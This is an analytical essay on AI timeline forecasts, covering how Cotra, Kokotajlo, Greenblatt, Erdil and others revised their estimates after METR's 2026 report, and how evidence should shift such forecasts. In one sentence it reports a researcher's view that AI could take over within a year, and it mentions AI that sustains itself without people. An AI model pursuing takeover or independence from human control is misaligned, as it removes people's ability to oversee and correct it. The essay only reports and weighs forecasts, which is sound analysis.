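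Brooks took the second step from Chris Urmson. He then cited a book of interviews by Martin Ford, in which 18 people expected general AI around 2099 on average. Brooks called them "wildly optimistic", although his own answer of 2200 had raised the average. By then he wished he had said 2300.

If general AI includes the ability to drive anywhere, it cannot arrive before a car that can drive anywhere, so it cannot be more likely than such a car to arrive by a given date. Someone who gives general AI a 40% chance by 2035 and such a car only a 20% chance has made a mistake.

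But the argument does not establish which forecast to change. Brooks trusted the date for self-driving cars, so he moved the date for general AI later. Someone with good reasons to expect general AI by 2035 should instead raise their estimate of the chance of the self-driving car, because a general AI could drive it. A forecast based on engineers gradually improving driving software would leave out that possibility.

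The driving date was also a weak basis for estimating when general AI will arrive. Brooks insisted that Urmson's 30 to 50 years referred to Level 5, but Urmson may have meant how long driverless cars would take to spread. In that case, his forecast puts no limit on when a machine could first drive anywhere, and a general AI in a laboratory would need only that ability, not widespread use.

AI has since proved major theorems but still can't drive everywhere, which Brooks considered a very low bar. He never claimed that a theorem-prover must be able to drive, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that AI can do some of the most demanding intellectual work without meeting that bar. The absence of a Level 5 car in 2026 is therefore poor evidence about when AI will be able to do scientific research.

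### Targets with and without physical work

Whether late robots and cars should change a forecast depends on what the forecast is about.

| Target | Includes physical work? | What late robots and cars suggest |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can take over AI research | No | Very little |
| AI that can do all white-collar work | No | Little, unless the obstacle also affects office work, such as unreliability |
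| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Yes | It cannot arrive until machines can drive and fold laundry |
| AI that could sustain itself without people | Yes, on a large scale | It probably comes later still |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts, and a 2.5% chance that it would be self-sufficient. She published these forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), she warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. That difference is as large as many of the shifts people make after surprises.

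Transformative AI is harder to place in the table because it is defined by its effects on society, however they come about. People who expect an intelligence explosion think automated researchers would soon solve robotics too, so today's clumsy robots would not delay things much. JS Denain and Anson Ho of Epoch AI are less sure. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), they argue that predictions of rapid transformation often rest entirely on AI becoming more capable, with no serious analysis of how hard the new technology would be to build. On their view, progress in mathematics should change forecasts of automated research much more than forecasts of a transformed economy.

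### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computation it would take to train, using the human brain as a guide. Two years later she moved her median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 (Cotra, 2022, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*).

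Her earlier estimate for 2036 had been 15%, so the odds rose about threefold. She worked out that, to justify this change, everything she had seen and thought since 2020 would have to be three times as likely if transformative AI came by 2036 as if it did not.

Unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks was a small part of why Cotra came to expect transformative AI sooner. It came sixth among her seven reasons, which she listed roughly in order of importance. The first was that she had been picturing AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially science, but now thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough. If that made research ten times faster, the remaining ten years of work would take one. Another reason was that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. Neither of these reasons is evidence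 that AI had advanced faster than expected.

Cotra also described pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large change would make her earlier estimate look unreasonable, which gave her an incentive to revise it slowly. But most of her friends and colleagues already expected transformative AI soon, and she rarely heard anyone say her dates were too early.

Cotra's 2020 forecast went wrong mainly by underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that she was close on spending and on the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year when the real figure was 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 4-fold and a 243-fold improvement. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other. For anyone using her model, correcting the growth rate is much more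 useful than moving the final date by a few years.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. A month later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. But Cotra still put the chance that AI research would be fully automated that year at 10%. Other forecasters had told her this was too high, and the new results made it seem about right again. She thought full automation was much more likely within three to five years.

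In August Cotra checked ten other predictions, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. AI had got a perfect score at the 2026 mathematics Olympiad. It was nowhere near organising a 100-guest wedding, and she could not tell whether it could manage a child's birthday party. She thought milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted.

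If her percentages were accurate, about five of the ten tasks should be done by December. By mid-August about four had been, counting a mathematics paper that she considered achieved "in spirit". That is somewhat ahead of schedule, but not very surprising.

Cotra decided not to "mechanically" raise her probabilities for the larger milestones. She had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. AI could therefore do well on her list even if fully automated research were still far off, so the likelihood ratio between that scenario and one where it is near is fairly close to 1.

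### Shorter estimates after the METR report

The AI Futures Project reacted much more strongly to METR's report. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A company with such a system would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI.

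Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was itself speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026. All the team's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

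They applied the updating rule directly by keeping only those of their model's possible futures in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. In the median remaining future, the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. When they added the evidence from May by also requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up that month, the forecast moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

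There are two reasons for caution. First, the surprise might be much smaller than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at 1.3, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. Second, the model may be wrong, since it assigned a probability of less than 4% to what happened. Lifland and colleagues looked for a fault in it but reached no firm conclusion.

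Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has revised his timelines in both directions. In August 2025, after a year of progress without big jumps, he judged very short timelines less likely (Redwood Research, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). In 2026 he raised his chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*). That change is equivalent to seeing evidence about 2.4 times as likely if such automation arrives by then as if it doesn't. He had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025, and now expected it to be faster.

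### Erdil's case for decades

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, gave a median of about 20 years for the automation of all remote work, with a 30% chance within ten. His main argument starts from revenue:

1. People who could work from home earn roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, so AI that did all their work might bring in about that much.
2. If the revenue of Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, kept growing at its long-run exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years.
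3. Fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled about every year in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000.
4. So full automation of remote work should take much longer than eight years.

A forecast based on AI revenue depends heavily on how much growth slows. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, as Todd notes. Reaching $20 trillion would take about 7.6 more doublings, which would happen in 2034 at one doubling a year. If growth slowed by 30% with each doubling, as Erdil suggested, it would take about 34 years. With a 10% slowdown it would take about 11, so Erdil's claim that any allowance for a slowdown leads to a multi-decade estimate is too strong.

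Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up its own development without much more hardware and data, because researchers need computing power to run experiments. He gave about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the following decade while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. METR's twofold estimate is far below tenfold, but it makes such an acceleration more plausible.

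His third argument uses Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks such as online research. He expected their advantage to keep shrinking as they took on harder work, so automating all remote jobs would need at least as much computation as the brains of the people now doing them. He estimated that in 20 years the world could afford about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

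AI revenue has so far grown faster than Erdil expected. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 discussion, he imagined single AI companies earning around $30 billion a year in ten years. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning at more than twice that rate. Erdil has also moved his automation forecast much earlier. In the 2023 discussion, his median for automating 99% of remote jobs was 40 years away, compared with 13 for Cotra and 4 for Kokotajlo. In November 2026 he expected full automation around 2040, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

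| Forecaster | Event | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI | 2050 (in 2020) | 2040 (in 2022) |
| Greenblatt | AI research fully automated by end of 2028 | About 15% | Just under 30% (in 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 (in August 2026) | Probably in 2027 (in November 2026) |
| Erdil | 99% of remote jobs, then all remote work, then full automation | About 2063 (in 2023), about 2045 (in 2025) | 2040 (in November 2026) |

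Erdil's figures cover slightly different events, but they have clearly moved toward earlier dates. He is the best-known advocate of multi-decade timelines, and his median is now about 14 years away. Patel had expected Erdil and Kokotajlo to debate but found that they agreed on a lot. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%.

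Erdil predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. A laundry robot like that would do little to settle their disagreement, since it fits both views.

### Slow effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with other forecasters less about what AI will be able to do than about how quickly it will change society. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took time to spread. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani restated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will change more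 slowly. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find faster ways to test drugs.

On this view, a theorem proved by AI or a disappointing chatbot should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AI will transform society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) says in a heading that readers who came round to its view because GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. Narayanan and Kapoor are being consistent, since they cannot dismiss AI's successes as irrelevant and then use its failures as support.

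Evidence about adoption is a better test, and it is mixed. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and Todd gives the actual figure as 5.7%. AI companies' revenue also beat almost every forecast. But Todd and most forecasters had predicted no large effects on employment or GDP yet, and he sees none. Robotaxis have spread slowly and still provide well under 1% of American ride-hailing trips.

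In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates that regulation delayed Waymo by only about five years. He points out that AI will not need government approval for some jobs, such as office work, and expects success in those jobs to help AI win approval for others. His point about office work is reasonable, but it is hard to say how much of Waymo's delay was regulatory, because the company was still improving its software at the time.

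Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can do open-ended research yet. They asked AI agents to write research papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. METR's finding doesn't contradict this, since AI can speed up coding and experiments while people still choose the questions and judge the results. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If reviewers accepted those papers, it would be much stronger evidence for early automation of AI research than another solved mathematics problem, because people who doubt such automation expect rejection.

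### Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about advanced AI for well over a decade, argued that no single milestone would persuade everyone that general AI is near. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone in the building knows at once that it is time to leave, and he thought AI would have no equivalent.

A comment under Cotra's 2022 post, *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, gives one reason to agree. The commenter argued that once a machine can do something, people start to say it never required much intelligence, and thought this had already happened with the language model GPT-3 and with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. By contrast, the bombing of Hiroshima had alerted the world to nuclear weapons while few existed. The commenter was replying to a reader who expected governments to restrict AI because they had acted so quickly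 in the 2020 pandemic.

METR's report is the closest thing to an alarm so far. Besides the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within a year. But Mowshowitz also writes that many people remain sceptical, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This fits Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well.

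One reply is that people can learn a great deal without any decisive milestone. If ten independent results were each 1.3 times as likely under the early view, together they would multiply the odds by almost 14. That would raise someone's confidence in the early view from 30% to 86%, but someone who started at 3% would reach only 30%. The two would still disagree after responding correctly to the same evidence. The calculation also requires the results to be independent, which AI milestones seldom are.

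Playing down a milestone after it is reached is sometimes justified. Many people once thought a machine would need something like general intelligence to play chess well. When computers did it with fast search, it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a bad test of general intelligence. But a sceptic who plays down every milestone makes their view impossible to refute. The best protection is to write down beforehand what result would change one's mind, and by how much.

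### Whose long-term estimate to trust

Todd compared forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. He counts the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because events had moved 70 to 90% as fast as it described. Its revenue forecast was too low. It had the leading company making $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

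This record gives people who expect general AI soon some extra credibility, but less than it seems to. In the AI Digest survey about 2025, respondents who expected general AI sooner were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue doesn't fit that remark well, because even the survey's optimistic participants underestimated it.

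Good short-term forecasters can still have bad long-term models. Cotra came third of the 421 people in that survey, but her 2020 model had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. The AI Futures Project did not predict the acceleration it now relies on. METR's report makes early dates more likely, but it is evidence against the model the project had used to calculate them. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous problem, such as one of the Millennium problems, by the end of 2027, although his dates for general AI were earlier than most people's.

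A near-term test can help us choose between two forecasters only if they expect different results, and 2027 should provide such a test. Suppose the AI Futures Project gives AI that can do all white-collar work a 50% chance of arriving by the end of that year, the middle of its range, and Erdil gives it 10%. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should put 83% on the project's view if the AI arrives. If it does not, she should put 64% on Erdil's view and still more than a third on the project's. But the project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and the project is urging companies to slow it. If companies or governments slow it substantially in 2027, we will not be able to tell from that year who was right.
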